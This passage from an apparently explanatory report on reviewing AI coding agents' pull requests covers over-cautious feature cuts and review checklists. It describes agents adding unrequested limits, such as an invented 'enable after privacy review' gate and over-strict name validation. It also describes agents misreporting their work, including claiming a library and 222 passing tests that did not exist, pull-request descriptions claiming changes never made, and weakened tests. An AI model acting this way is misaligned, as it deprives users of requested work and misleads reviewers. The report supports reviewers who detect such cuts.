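Tightened validation is perhaps the easiest of these cuts to approve, because the diff replaces one line with another that is about as long and looks more precise. Programmers often learn to accept only characters they know to be safe, and to distrust apostrophes in particular because attackers can use them to insert commands into a badly written database query. But the usual defence is to send the text to the database separately from the command, which protects the query and still allows names like O'Brien.

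Guidance for coding agents can encourage hardening of this kind. One set of instructions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells the agent to test its changes with missing values, malformed input, very large input and unusual characters. It also tells the agent to confirm that the code still handles legitimate input as before, because "a defensive check that rejects a valid case is a new bug".

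A stricter check can be legitimate when it matches a limit that already exists. If the database column holds only 50 characters, a longer name would fail later, so rejecting it early with a clear message is an improvement. A restriction to A–Z may also suit a username that appears in web addresses, but not a field for people's real names, where it would reject Zoë.

The reviewer can try a few names that the service accepted before, including one with an accent and one with an apostrophe. For a more thorough check, the reviewer can run the new function over the names already in the database and count how many it rejects. Only the count is needed, so nobody has to copy the names off the server. If the function rejects any, the project needs to decide what will happen to those customers.

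Loosening a check can also be a cut. For example, some of Wynter's agents removed a validator to satisfy a rule about imports. For any change to validation, the reviewer needs one input that should pass and one that should fail.

### An export option that disappears

The service already had a command that exported customers in JSON, another text format for data. The agent added CSV to it:

```diff
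 @cli.command()
-@option("--include-archived", is_flag=True)
-def export(include_archived):
-    rows = db.customers(include_archived=include_archived)
-    write_json(rows)
+@option("--format", default="json")
+def export(format):
+    rows = db.customers(include_archived=False)
+    write_rows(rows, format)
```

The new `--format` option works, but `--include-archived` has gone. Staff can no longer export the records of customers whose accounts the company has archived.

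The diff can look like a simple replacement because it adds one option on the line where it removes another. The omission also resembles the respected privacy practice of sharing no more personal data than a task requires. But `--include-archived` was off by default, so the command already left out archived customers unless someone asked for them.

Anyone who uses the old option will get an error, which at least makes the loss obvious. It would be harder to notice if the agent had kept the option and ignored it:

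```diff
 @option("--include-archived", is_flag=True)
-def export(include_archived):
-    rows = db.customers(include_archived=include_archived)
-    write_json(rows)
+@option("--format", default="json")
+def export(include_archived, format):
+    rows = db.customers(include_archived=False)
+    write_rows(rows, format)
```

The command now accepts `--include-archived` but exports a file with no archived customers in it. A user of the code editor Cursor describes the same kind of fault in a forum post, *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*. The habits it lists include treating a command as finished once the program recognises its name, whether or not the command does its job. The post gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common this is.

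Legitimate edits also remove options. A developer might rename `--include-archived` to `--archived`, which keeps the behaviour available, or retire it after warning users for several months, which usually leaves a notice in the documentation. To check, the reviewer can compare the command's help text before and after the change, then search the project for scripts that use the missing option. Running the old command on test data with one archived customer would expose both versions of the fault.

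In *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, another Cursor user reports that an agent cut a project's Makefile from about 110 lines to about 31 on 15 June 2026. A Makefile is a file of named shortcuts, so that typing `make test`, for example, runs a project's tests. According to the report, the agent replaced the whole file with one that contained little besides the user's new shortcuts for migrations, which are changes to a database's structure.

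The team lost its shortcuts for installing, building, testing and deploying the software, and for running a local Redis database. According to the commit message, the change "streamlined" the migration commands and removed deprecated ones (those marked for retirement), but the user says the removed commands were still in use and nobody had asked to remove them. The fix was to restore the old contents by hand and merge them with the new shortcuts.

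The lost lines would have been visible in the diff, but the commit changed about 62 files, most of them for unrelated work. The user thought this made the deletion easy to miss in review. The commit message would not have helped, because it described the loss as a deliberate clean-up.

Nothing in the report suggests a safety motive. The user believed the agent had either not read the file or misunderstood it. This is one person's account, and the user was not sure which of two models had made the change. A forum member who replied thought the agent's quality could be the problem and asked for session details so that Cursor could investigate, but the user declined to provide them.

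Reviewers can use the same check whatever the agent's motive. In this case, a list of the shortcuts before and after the change would have revealed the loss, whether the agent had removed them out of caution or carelessness.

### A comment where the download link should be

The issue asked for a CSV download link on the customer page. The agent wrote the function that produces the file, but did not connect it to the page:

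```diff
+def download_csv(request):
+    rows = db.customers(include_archived=False)
+    return csv_response(rows)
+
 app.route("/customers", customer_page)
+# CSV download: enable after privacy review
```

In this service, `app.route` maps a URL to the function that handles it. The placeholder comment is where the new route should be, so staff have no link or URL for downloading the file. The agent's test still passes because it calls `download_csv` directly.

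The comment makes the agent appear to defer to human judgement on privacy. Many companies hold privacy reviews, so a reviewer may assume that somebody has arranged one. In the invented company, nobody has, so the condition the agent made up for finishing the work may never be met.

Developers write similar comments for good reasons. *Wait For It* (2019) studied self-admitted technical debt, or comments in which developers acknowledge that code is temporary or incomplete. It identified an "on-hold" type, in which the developer is waiting for a particular event or for work elsewhere. In one example from the open-source project Apache Camel, the developer was waiting for another function to change or for an outside bug to be fixed.

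A genuine on-hold comment usually lets the reviewer check that the wait is real. "Enable after privacy review, issue 412" points to an issue the reviewer can open. If the issue exists and someone is responsible for it, the comment probably records a real decision. If the review has already happened, the code should be switched on. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (2020) gives an example of a comment that stayed in the code after the blocking issue had been closed. The invented comment has no issue number, date or name, so the quickest check is to ask who is doing the review.

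The Cursor forum post on coding anti-patterns describes agents that relabel missing work as a future task or an outside obstacle. It suggests that reviewers accept such a delay only if they know exactly what is unavailable, what the agent tried, and what would allow the work to resume.

Some placeholders are a planned part of development. *A-JIT* (2026) proposes a system in which developers and agents can mark unfinished code with an explicit "hole". The hole can describe the missing behaviour, including the expected inputs and outputs, so that an agent can fill it in later. A hole with this description clearly shows that the code is incomplete and what would complete it, whereas the phrase "in a real implementation", which *Decalage* found in stubs from one small model, shows only that something is missing.

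Teams also legitimately ship features switched off and turn them on later through a setting, which can look like one of these cuts. A reviewer should be able to turn on the setting in a test environment and use the feature, but the download in the invented example has no such setting.

A reviewer can find the gap here by opening the customer page and looking for the link. When the result is less visible, the reviewer can temporarily replace the new function with one that does nothing and rerun the tests. If the tests for the finished feature still pass, they do not depend on that function. *Building to the Test* reports this check on table components built by its agents. In one run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, because a demonstration program contained its own copy. In another run, where the demonstration used the library, the same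 change broke 12 of the 29.

This method would not work with the agent's own test of `download_csv`. That test calls the function directly, so it would fail if the function did nothing, even though staff cannot reach the function. The reviewer needs a test that starts on the customer page, as a user would.

### The email that nobody wrote

The issue also called for the service to email a copy of the file to whoever ran the export. The pull request contains no code, stub or comment for this, and the agent did not remove anything. A reviewer could read every line of the diff, find no fault with the CSV writer, and still not notice that the email is missing.

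The service did not send these emails before the change either, so the diff does not show that they are missing. The checks that expose the other cuts also fail, because the reviewer has no previously working email to try, no old test to restore, and no missing option to look for in the help text.

The reviewer can find the gap only by comparing the diff with the request. They can split the issue into separate behaviours and look for the code that produces each one. This issue calls for CSV output from the command, a download link, an emailed copy and simpler delete code. The reviewer searches the diff for code that sends email and finds none.

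The agent's description is no substitute for the issue, because a description like "Adds CSV export" can match the diff even when the issue asked for more. Descriptions can also be inaccurate. Gong and colleagues sorted 432 agent pull requests in which the description did not fully match the code. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes. These percentages are shares of the mismatched pull requests, not of all agent pull requests.

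An agent can even claim to have written the central part of a request when it hasn't. One agent in *Building to the Test* reported that it had built the requested library of table components, including sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed. It had actually written one 1,758-line application file and no library.

Meiklejohn (2026) describes the same problem in *Babysitting the Agent*. He finds that the agent works until "the appearance of finishing is defensible" and then waits for him to find what is missing. He wrote 52 new safeguards in two weeks, each in response to something the agent had just done. This is one developer's experience with his own projects, and he does not attribute the behaviour to safety rules.

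Little is known about how often reviewers notice missing work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected agent pull requests and attributed 15 of the rejections to incomplete implementation. Incomplete work might be rare, reviewers might seldom notice it, or they might ask for the rest instead of rejecting the pull request. The study cannot separate these explanations because its sample excludes merged pull requests, including any with gaps that reviewers missed.

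The agent in the invented example may have had a good reason to omit the email. A file of customer records could reach the wrong person, and some companies forbid emailing such files. If the agent had raised this concern, the reviewer could have asked for a link that only staff can open. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers are often unsure of the intent behind an agent's design choices, and recommends that agents attach a short explanation. One sentence would have been enough here: "I did not add the email because it would send personal data outside the service."

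## What do published checklists for AI pull requests ask, and what do they leave out?

Published checklists for AI pull requests mostly cover missing protection, such as absent input validation, deleted tests or a dropped login check. Guides from GitHub, Microsoft and the tutorial site Real Python include no direct question about whether a working feature has disappeared or whether a new check refuses too much. Some of their other questions could still help a reviewer notice these problems.

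### GitHub's ten-minute review

Andrea Griffiths, a developer advocate at GitHub, sets out a review minute by minute in the company's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. The news aggregator AI Nexus Daily (2026) dates it 7 May 2026. The URL of a duplicate on GitHub's blog contains the year 2024, which must be a mistake because the text cites a study from January 2026.

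The timetable has six steps:

- **Minutes 1–2:** Look at the list of files and the size of the diff, and decide whether the change is narrow or complex.
- **Minutes 2–3:** Check anything that affects continuous integration (CI), the automated checks that run on each proposed change. Flag whatever weakens them.
- **Minutes 3–5:** Search the repository for existing code that does the same job as each new helper function.
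- **Minutes 5–8:** Pick the most important logic change and trace it from input to output.
- **Minutes 8–9:** Run through a security list if the change handles untrusted input or a workflow that calls a language model.
- **Minutes 9–10:** For any substantial logic change, require a test that fails on the old code. Ask for a rollback plan if the change is risky.

Griffiths also describes five red flags. "CI gaming" means getting the checks to pass by weakening them, and "code reuse blindness" means rewriting something the project already has. "Hallucinated correctness" is code that compiles and passes every test but is wrong. "Agentic ghosting" means that an agent stops responding to review comments or keeps missing their point. The last red flag is untrusted input in automated workflows, where an outsider's text could control commands.

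A reviewer who followed this guide on the invented customer-records pull request would find the deleted email-search test, because the guide's questions about CI gaming cover removed tests. The reviewer would then need an explicit justification before continuing the review, and asking for one would probably expose the early exit.

Tracing a path is less reliable. The reviewer would probably choose the CSV export as the most important change. They would find the missing download link if they started from the customer page, but not if they started from `download_csv`. Either way, they would not have traced the delete function or tried to save the name Zoë.

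The requirement for a new test has a similar gap. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code shows that the agent added or fixed something. The agent's CSV test does this, because the old code could not write CSV. To detect lost functionality, the reviewer needs a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code, as the deleted search test would have.

The CI questions cover whether the agent removed or skipped any tests, and whether a CI step now runs only under a new condition. Reviewers would catch more if they also asked these questions about product features. In the invented pull request, the agent made similar changes to the archive option and the email search.

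### How the guides compare

GitHub also has an undated documentation page on reviewing AI-generated code. It tells reviewers to watch for tests that the AI deleted or skipped instead of fixing, and to be sceptical of code that "looks right" but doesn't match their intent. The page includes sample prompts for questioning an AI assistant about the change, including one about what assumptions the code makes about users.

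Microsoft's *Developer and AI Code Reviewer* (2025) is for developers who use the company's .NET programming platform. It covers six areas, from interface design to code style. It asks reviewers to require tests for new public methods and to guard against unnecessary changes to existing tests.

Real Python offers a five-step workflow: establish what the code should do, run automated checks, read the riskiest parts first, look for common AI mistakes, then fix the problems and verify the fixes. The fourth step has tables that pair each kind of mistake with a question, such as whether comments and docstrings (the descriptions attached to functions) still match the code. That question would help with the invented delete function, whose docstring does not match its code.

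An unsigned blog post, Vibe Code Fix's *How to Actually Review a Claude Code Diff (Without Trusting It)*, comes closest to asking about these cuts. It promotes the site's own checklist, which includes the item "Nothing that was working before is quietly gone." The post recommends reading every deleted line first, asking why it existed, and then checking whether its replacement is equivalent.

The table shows whether each of these five guides covers the edits in the invented pull request. "Directly" means the guide tells reviewers to look for that kind of loss. "Indirectly" means an item about something else would give reviewers a reason to question the edit. The table leaves out GitHub's sample prompts and general questions about whether the code is correct or does what the team wanted, since those could apply to every row. Some of the marks are judgement calls.

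| Edit | GitHub guide | GitHub documentation | Microsoft | Real Python | Vibe Code Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Indirectly | Not at all | Indirectly | Indirectly | Directly |
| Early exit | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Directly |
| Tightened validation | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Directly |
| Missing option | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Indirectly | Directly |
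| Placeholder comment | Indirectly | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Indirectly |

Several of the indirect marks depend on details of the edit. Microsoft's test requirement could expose a stub in a new public method, but not necessarily in an old function that the agent had emptied. The documentation page and Microsoft's guide would lead a reviewer to the early exit only because the agent also deleted or changed a test. Real Python warns that changing a function's signature can break code that depends on it. That warning would draw a reviewer's attention to the missing archive option, but less so if the agent had kept the option and ignored it.

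Vibe Code Fix's reading order also has a weakness. A reviewer who starts with the deleted lines will find only the missing test, because the early exit removes no lines from the search function. The post's advice to look for files that the agent should have changed but didn't is more useful for finding unfinished work. In the invented pull request, it could help the reviewer notice that the customer page is unchanged.

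Two lists from companies that sell tools for AI-written code include advice the others lack. OpenHands' *The Complete Code Review Checklist* warns reviewers not to trust a function's body just because its signature looks reasonable, which is how a stub can get through review. It also recommends a demonstration for anything users will see, which would reveal the missing download link.

In *Reviewing AI-generated code*, Wang gives an example of a restriction that takes effect too early. A trial lasts 14 days, but the code locks the account on day 14, when the user should still have access. Wang presents this as a mistake in business logic, not as excessive caution. He advises comparing boundaries and limits with the specification, which would catch the error in either case.

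### Questions about missing checks

The checklists' questions about restrictions are mostly about missing or weak ones. GitHub's guide tells reviewers to look for missing permission checks and "missing validation on external values". Real Python's list of risky areas includes missing type or length checks and a missing early return, and its security table adds a dropped login or ownership check. For operations that need authorisation, OpenHands tells reviewers to look for "the missing or assumed check". None of these guides includes a check that is too strict or a function that returns too soon.

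The same is true of the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP recommends adding tests with invalid inputs, expired tokens and malformed data, all of which a program should normally refuse. An over-strict name check would pass these tests. OWASP also warns at length about agents that edit more than the request called for, but does not warn about agents that deliver less.

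In its guide, Microsoft asks reviewers to make sure that checks for null (a missing value) are consistent, and to think about defensive programming. One sample comment to Copilot requests code that does nothing if a resource already exists, which is a legitimate early exit. Another reads only "This should never be null." It could instead be a request to remove a needless check, but Microsoft does not explain it.

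A reviewer asked to look for missing checks may welcome an excessive one. This is an inference from the guides' wording; their publishers did not test it. In the invented pull request, a reviewer who asks whether the service validates customer names will see a new pattern that permits only certain characters, the kind of allow-list that OpenHands recommends over a list of forbidden characters. The reviewer will answer yes, and nothing prompts them to test a name like O'Brien. The early exit in the search function likewise seems to satisfy a question about security, because its comment mentions personal data.

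A survey suggests that reviewers also worry less about excessive restriction than about other problems. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing human-written and AI-written pull requests. In answers to an open question about the difference, 158 said AI work was harder to approve. The paper groups their reasons into eight themes, including missing project context, plausible but wrong code, and security. None of the themes is excessive restriction, although individual answers may have mentioned it. The closest is unnecessary complexity, which covers over-engineered and duplicated code.

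There is also evidence against the inference. Luo and colleagues asked 20 developers to judge 800 runs in which a coding agent had completed its task. The developers would have accepted the output as it stood in 38% of cases with an unnecessary precaution, compared with 78% of cases without one. Where the project's own code or documents showed that the feared failure could not happen, the figures were 45% and 78%.

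But the researchers had also asked them to mark any unnecessary actions, a question most published guides leave out. The study had no comparison group that judged the same work without that prompt. The precautions also added work to finished tasks rather than removing features. A developer may object to a pointless backup and still approve a strict name check that looks like good security practice.

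### Reasons to put missing checks first

The guides' emphasis on missing checks is defensible because a missing check can do serious harm. If the invented service lost its login check, a stranger could copy every customer record before anyone noticed. Refusing to save the name O'Brien annoys a customer, but the company can restore the old rule once it understands the complaint. The difference is smaller when an excessive restriction fails silently, as in the email search, but the company can still fix the restriction more easily than it can recover leaked data.

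AI-written code also has a record of security faults. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. The code was less secure when people had an AI assistant to help them, yet those people expressed greater confidence in its security. Defra, the UK government's environment department, tells its developers to check AI-generated code for broken access controls and for vulnerability to injection attacks (commands hidden in a program's input), which better input validation can help prevent.

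Weakened tests also belong on a checklist because they can hide any kind of fault, including a feature cut, and a reviewer can spot a deleted test without understanding the whole change. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 46.9% of respondents chose missing or weak tests as one of the two main reasons they would stop reviewing an AI pull request.

A ten-minute review can't cover everything, and OpenHands acknowledges that nobody will run its whole list on every pull request. Nobody knows how often safety instructions lead agents to cut features, so a checklist author with room for five red flags has little reason to include this one. That doesn't settle whether adding an item would help reviewers catch more.

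### Whether general questions fill the gap

A general question about intent could cover some of what the specific items miss. GitHub's documentation tells reviewers to ask, "Does this code solve the right problem?" Real Python goes further and has them establish the purpose from sources such as the issue, the specification or the original prompt before reading any code. A reviewer who did that with the invented issue would have a good chance of noticing that nobody wrote the email.

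Spec Coding's *Generated code review*, another unsigned guide, makes this more mechanical by telling reviewers to stop if any agreed criterion has no matching evidence or if the agent's final answer does not mention known gaps. This works best when the team has written down its criteria, but the invented company's issue contains only four short requests.

Neither GitHub's ten-minute timetable nor Microsoft's guide includes a step for comparing the diff with the issue. GitHub's timetable advises asking for a smaller pull request if the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence, but "adds CSV export" would pass that test even if some of the requested work was missing. Microsoft's guide warns that AI "may solve the immediate task but miss long-term concerns", but a reviewer would need to check whether the AI solved the immediate task at all.

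Even a reviewer who carefully compares the change with the request will miss some losses, because people rarely list everything that must keep working. The invented issue does not mention searching by email address or saving names with accents, so a reviewer could confirm every item in it and still approve both cuts. Vibe Code Fix's question about what worked before covers these losses, but not the missing email, which the service had never sent.

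It is unclear how consistently reviewers apply the general checklists. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by the time they take, with 1 taking the most time. Understanding intent from the description had an average rank of 2.98 for human-written pull requests and 4.01 for AI-written ones. Running the code or exploring its behaviour had an average rank of 5.98 for human-written pull requests and 4.91 for AI-written ones.

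Even so, reviewers may pay just as much attention to what the team asked for. They may distrust descriptions written by an AI and look elsewhere, and checking a change against its requirements remained common for both kinds of pull request. Respondents also reported their own habits, and the rankings do not measure how long each activity took. Reviewers who spend more time running the code could find several of the invented cuts, provided they try the old features as well as the new export.

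## Does a checklist make reviewers catch more?

In the experiment closest to this question, telling reviewers which kind of fault to look for greatly raised the share of real faults they reported. Giving them a checklist as well made no significant difference. Results from other checklist experiments conflict, partly because the experiments compared different things. None of them included a feature that an agent had omitted out of caution, so the results only partly apply to that problem.

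### An instruction and a checklist compared

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues recruited 150 people for an online code review. Most were software engineers, and 65% reviewed code daily. Everyone reviewed the same 160-line Java change, which let users register for a web service.

The researchers deliberately put two security faults in the change to measure how many reviewers would notice them. If a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

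Braz and colleagues randomly divided the reviewers into four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and received a definition of a software vulnerability. The third and fourth groups received the same instructions plus a checklist.

Both checklists came from OWASP's code review guide, which lists 78 items. The third group's checklist had 22 items, including two that matched the seeded faults and some that did not apply to the change. The fourth group's checklist had seven, all relevant to the change. Reviewers could answer each item with yes, no or irrelevant, and the software warned them if they left any unresolved.

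| What reviewers received | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The paper prints the last percentage as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

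The abstract overstates the instruction's effect by saying that it made detection eight times more probable. Eight of the 33 uninstructed reviewers (24%) found at least one fault, compared with 84 of the 117 in the other three groups (72%), so the probability tripled. The eightfold increase was in the odds, the number of reviewers who found a fault divided by the number who did not.

### Why the instruction helped and the list did not

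Uninstructed reviewers who missed the password in the log most often said they had been focusing on something other than security. One had been looking at the code's structure and readability. Recognising a logged password as a fault takes little specialist knowledge, which may be why the instruction helped reviewers catch it so much more often.

MD5 was a different kind of problem because reviewers who missed it mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience, whether or not they had received the instruction. The checklist did not solve this either, and one reviewer who had a checklist considered the algorithm and judged it a good choice. A checklist item can direct a reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer still has to recognise that the line is wrong.

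Naming the concern also seems to help people who write code. Braz and colleagues describe an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 computer science students had to write code for storing passwords. None of the 20 whose task did not mention security stored them securely. Of the 20 whose task explicitly required a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security.

Of the 76 reviewers who had a checklist, 32 called it helpful, and several said they went back to the logging code because of an item on it. But the share who found the fault there was 46% both with and without a checklist. Those reviewers might have found the fault without the checklist, or it may have helped some people and distracted others. A few said they ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

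The result does not rule out a moderate benefit. The comparison between the instruction alone and the instruction with a checklist had only 117 participants, and Braz and colleagues had calculated that their main analysis needed 143. Their published standard errors allow a wide range of effects. For the shorter checklist and the MD5 fault, for example, the 95% range runs from less than half the odds of detection to four times the odds.

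The experiment also had no group that received a checklist without the instruction, so it did not test whether a checklist alone helps reviewers who have no particular concern in mind. If a team added the question "Has anything stopped working that nobody asked to remove?" to its review template, that item would also give reviewers a specific concern to look for.

### Experiments with less experienced reviewers

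In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested checklists on professional Java developers at an outsourcing company in India, most of whom did not regularly review code. They analysed results from 67 developers, each of whom reviewed three changes to the text editor jEdit, looking for functional faults.

One group had no aid, another had an 18-item checklist, and a third had software that guided them through the same items one class or method at a time and highlighted the relevant code. Every fault had at least one related item, but no item stated where the fault was. The table shows the average share of faults each group found.

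| Change under review | No aid | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, 3 faults | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large A, 9 faults | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large B, 10 faults | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |

Across all three changes, reviewers in the checklist group found on average only slightly more than half a fault more than those with no aid. The groups' average shares of faults detected did not differ significantly. A separate analysis suggested that the guided version helped with the small change, but that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as stress and review time. The guided group averaged 82 minutes for the three reviews, compared with about 51 for the other two groups.

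Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had expected both versions to help by reducing cognitive load, the amount of working memory that a task uses. Reviewers with the ordinary checklist reported a lower load on Large B, and they found faults there faster than the group with no aid. But on the small change, people who reported a higher load found more faults. The researchers suggest that inexperienced reviewers must make an effort to find anything, so making a review feel easier may not improve it.

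We can't infer much about experienced reviewers from these figures, because almost everyone did badly. On average, participants correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about the two large changes, and a checklist can't do much for someone who doesn't understand the code.

In a smaller experiment, reviewers with a checklist found fewer errors than those without one, though the difference could be due to chance. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, gave 20 final-year computer science students a 156-line Java program with 18 seeded errors. They reported that the ten students without a checklist found 43% of the errors and the ten with one found 35%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.267), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about 27% of such experiments even if the checklist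 had no effect.

That conclusion depends on an unusual way of averaging. Akinola and Osofisan divided each group of ten into imaginary teams of one, two, three and four people, then averaged the four team scores, so the first student in each group counted for a quarter of the result. The first student happened to have the lowest score in the group without a checklist and the joint highest in the group with one.

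The plain average of the individual scores is 46% without a checklist and 33% with one. The same kind of statistical test on those scores gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the students with the checklist do seem to have done worse. They also stopped sooner, after an average of 42 minutes compared with 59, which may explain part of the gap. But one small class reviewing one program is not enough to show that checklists generally do harm.

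Another study with students was more favourable. According to Braz and colleagues, *The Effect of Checklist in Code Review for Inexperienced Students* (Rong, Li and colleagues, 2012) found evidence that checklists can help guide students through a review. Jenkins and Ademoye (2011) had students check their own code against a list before handing it in, but called the results inconclusive.

Chong, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2021), in *Assessing the Students’ Understanding and their Mistakes in Code Review Checklists*, studied 1,791 checklist questions from 394 students. Braz and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the students could anticipate likely faults and write reasonably good checklists. This is useful for a team planning to write its own checklist, but it does not show that reviewers catch more with one.

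### Why the results conflict

Older experiments on code inspection, a more formal kind of review with a set procedure and a meeting, also have mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one by Oladele and Adedayo, in which undergraduates with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms (objections to things that were not faults). Porter and colleagues, and Lanubile and Visaggio, found no significant difference in the number of faults detected, but their participants inspected written software requirements rather than code.

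Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the reviewers without a checklist already knew. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, the instructed group already knew to look for security faults, so the checklist had less to add. In the experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, reviewers were looking for functional faults of any kind, and the checklist could suggest where to start. Undergraduates may also learn more from a checklist than people who review code every day. That would fit the results of Rong and of Oladele and Adedayo, but not those of Akinola and Osofisan.

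Checklists also differ in how much they help a reviewer investigate. Akinola and Osofisan note that many items are too general, and that it is often unclear when and how to answer them. Two reviewers could tick every box after doing very different reviews. One might take each question in turn and search the whole program for the answer, while the other might read the program first and fill in the list afterwards.

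More detailed guidance has sometimes worked better. Akinola and Osofisan report that in the experiment by Porter and colleagues, people who followed a scenario, a specific procedure for inspecting the document, found more faults than those with a checklist or no aid. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite further studies that found an advantage for scenarios and others that found none. Their own guided checklist did worst on Large A, perhaps because it gave reviewers too little freedom to decide how to read a complicated change.

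Even the disappointing results may overstate how much checklists help, because Braz and colleagues and Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues both made sure that their lists covered the seeded faults. A working team has to write its list before it knows what is wrong with the next pull request.

### Faults of omission and faults of commission

A fault of commission is wrong code, such as the use of MD5. A fault of omission is missing code, such as the missing email in the invented pull request, and is probably harder to catch.

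An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers comes close to testing this, although they did not design it to do so. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a Java change for managing employees' holidays. The change had two versions, each with a different security fault.

One version inserted user text directly into a database command, which allows SQL injection. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative number.

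Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 (65%) found the fault, compared with 14 of the 66 who reviewed the second (21%, although the figure in the paper's text is 18%). The second group does not seem to have been less careful, because 56% of them found an ordinary logic bug that was in both versions, compared with 49% of the first group.

The SQL injection was visible as a badly built command, but the missing range check left no such pattern. This suggests reviewers notice unsafe code more readily than missing code. However, SQL injection is also one of the best-known security faults, and many of the reviewers who caught it said it was common and easy to notice. The experiment cannot separate the effects of visibility and familiarity.

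Braz and colleagues then told reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the range check did. No group took a second look without the warning, so some of these reviewers might have found the fault just by rereading the code.

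Even after the warning, 45 of the 66 reviewers whose code had the missing range check did not find it. Eight reviewers said they had mistaken the logic bug for the vulnerability. A reviewer who knows that something is wrong may stop at the first problem that fits. In a pull request with several cuts, a reviewer who finds the stubbed delete function could stop before reaching the search.

*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) helps explain why omissions are hard to spot. It is based on observations of reviewers whom others had recommended as especially good, followed by interviews. These reviewers usually began by working out the context of a change. As they read, they compared the actual implementation with the solution they expected and the one they considered ideal. On this account, a reviewer would notice that an email is missing only if they had expected one.

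### What a question about lost behaviour could achieve

Reviewers will probably catch more cuts if their team explicitly asks them to look for behaviour that has disappeared or that the agent never delivered. The evidence for this is strongest for cuts that leave something visible in the diff. It does not show how large the gain would be, and it gives little reason to expect a long checklist to help much more than a clear question.

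The stubbed delete function, the early exit in the search and the stricter name check all resemble the password in the log. A reviewer can see the relevant lines and recognise the problem with little specialist knowledge, but may miss it while thinking about something else. Published guides mostly direct reviewers' attention to missing protection, and Akinola and Osofisan warn that reviewers may overlook whole classes of fault that a checklist leaves out.

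Safety-motivated cuts look like precautions, unlike a password in a log file, so an instruction to focus on security could make reviewers more willing to approve them. This is a guess, because none of the changes in these experiments contained an excessive restriction, but it is still a good reason to ask about lost behaviour separately.

The missing email is harder to catch because the reviewer also has to read the issue. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, reviewers could work out the fault from the code alone. A list of the requested behaviours might therefore help more than the security checklists did, because it would give the reviewer information that isn't in the code. These experiments didn't test such a list.

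Directing attention to one kind of fault could cause reviewers to miss others, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Less is More* could not test this, because its authors had removed other faults from the code. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an earlier controlled experiment in which a comment pointing out a bug did not lead reviewers to search for similar bugs at the expense of other kinds.

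Reading tests first also seems to do little harm. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which people who did this found more of the faults in the tests and the same proportion of those in the rest of the code. That order might help a reviewer notice the deleted test for email search. But when participants in the 2021 experiment looked again for a vulnerability, none of them found the ordinary logic bug. A direct warning may narrow attention more than a comment or a reading order does.

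A checklist might also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan's students raised about three each, with or without a checklist, while Oladele and Adedayo found far fewer with one. *Less is More* reports no figures for false alarms. Every change in the main experiments contained faults, so the results do not show how often a prompted reviewer would object to a faultless pull request. A reviewer asked about lost behaviour will sometimes challenge a removal that the team wanted.

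The effect could also change with repeated use. Participants in the 2022 experiment saw the security instruction once, just before a single review. Developers who see the same sentence on every pull request may stop reading it. But practice might also make a good question more useful, since participants in Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' study said they needed more time to get used to their checklists.

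## How much do reviewers miss when time is short?

Nobody seems to have measured how many safety-motivated cuts reviewers catch when they are short of time. The closest experiment used ordinary faults and set no deadline, yet about half the reviewers missed each of two faults in a change of five short files. Conditions may be worse in practice, since many reviewers feel more hurried than they did before AI tools, and most agent pull requests in one large collection had no recorded human review.

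### The same fault at the top and bottom of the list

GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. A reviewer who runs out of time or attention is therefore likely to neglect the end of the list. *First Come First Served* tested whether faults there are harder to catch.

The experiment had 106 participants, 72 of whom were software developers. They reviewed an invented Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The researchers asked them to review it as they normally would, without telling them that two of the files contained a seeded fault.

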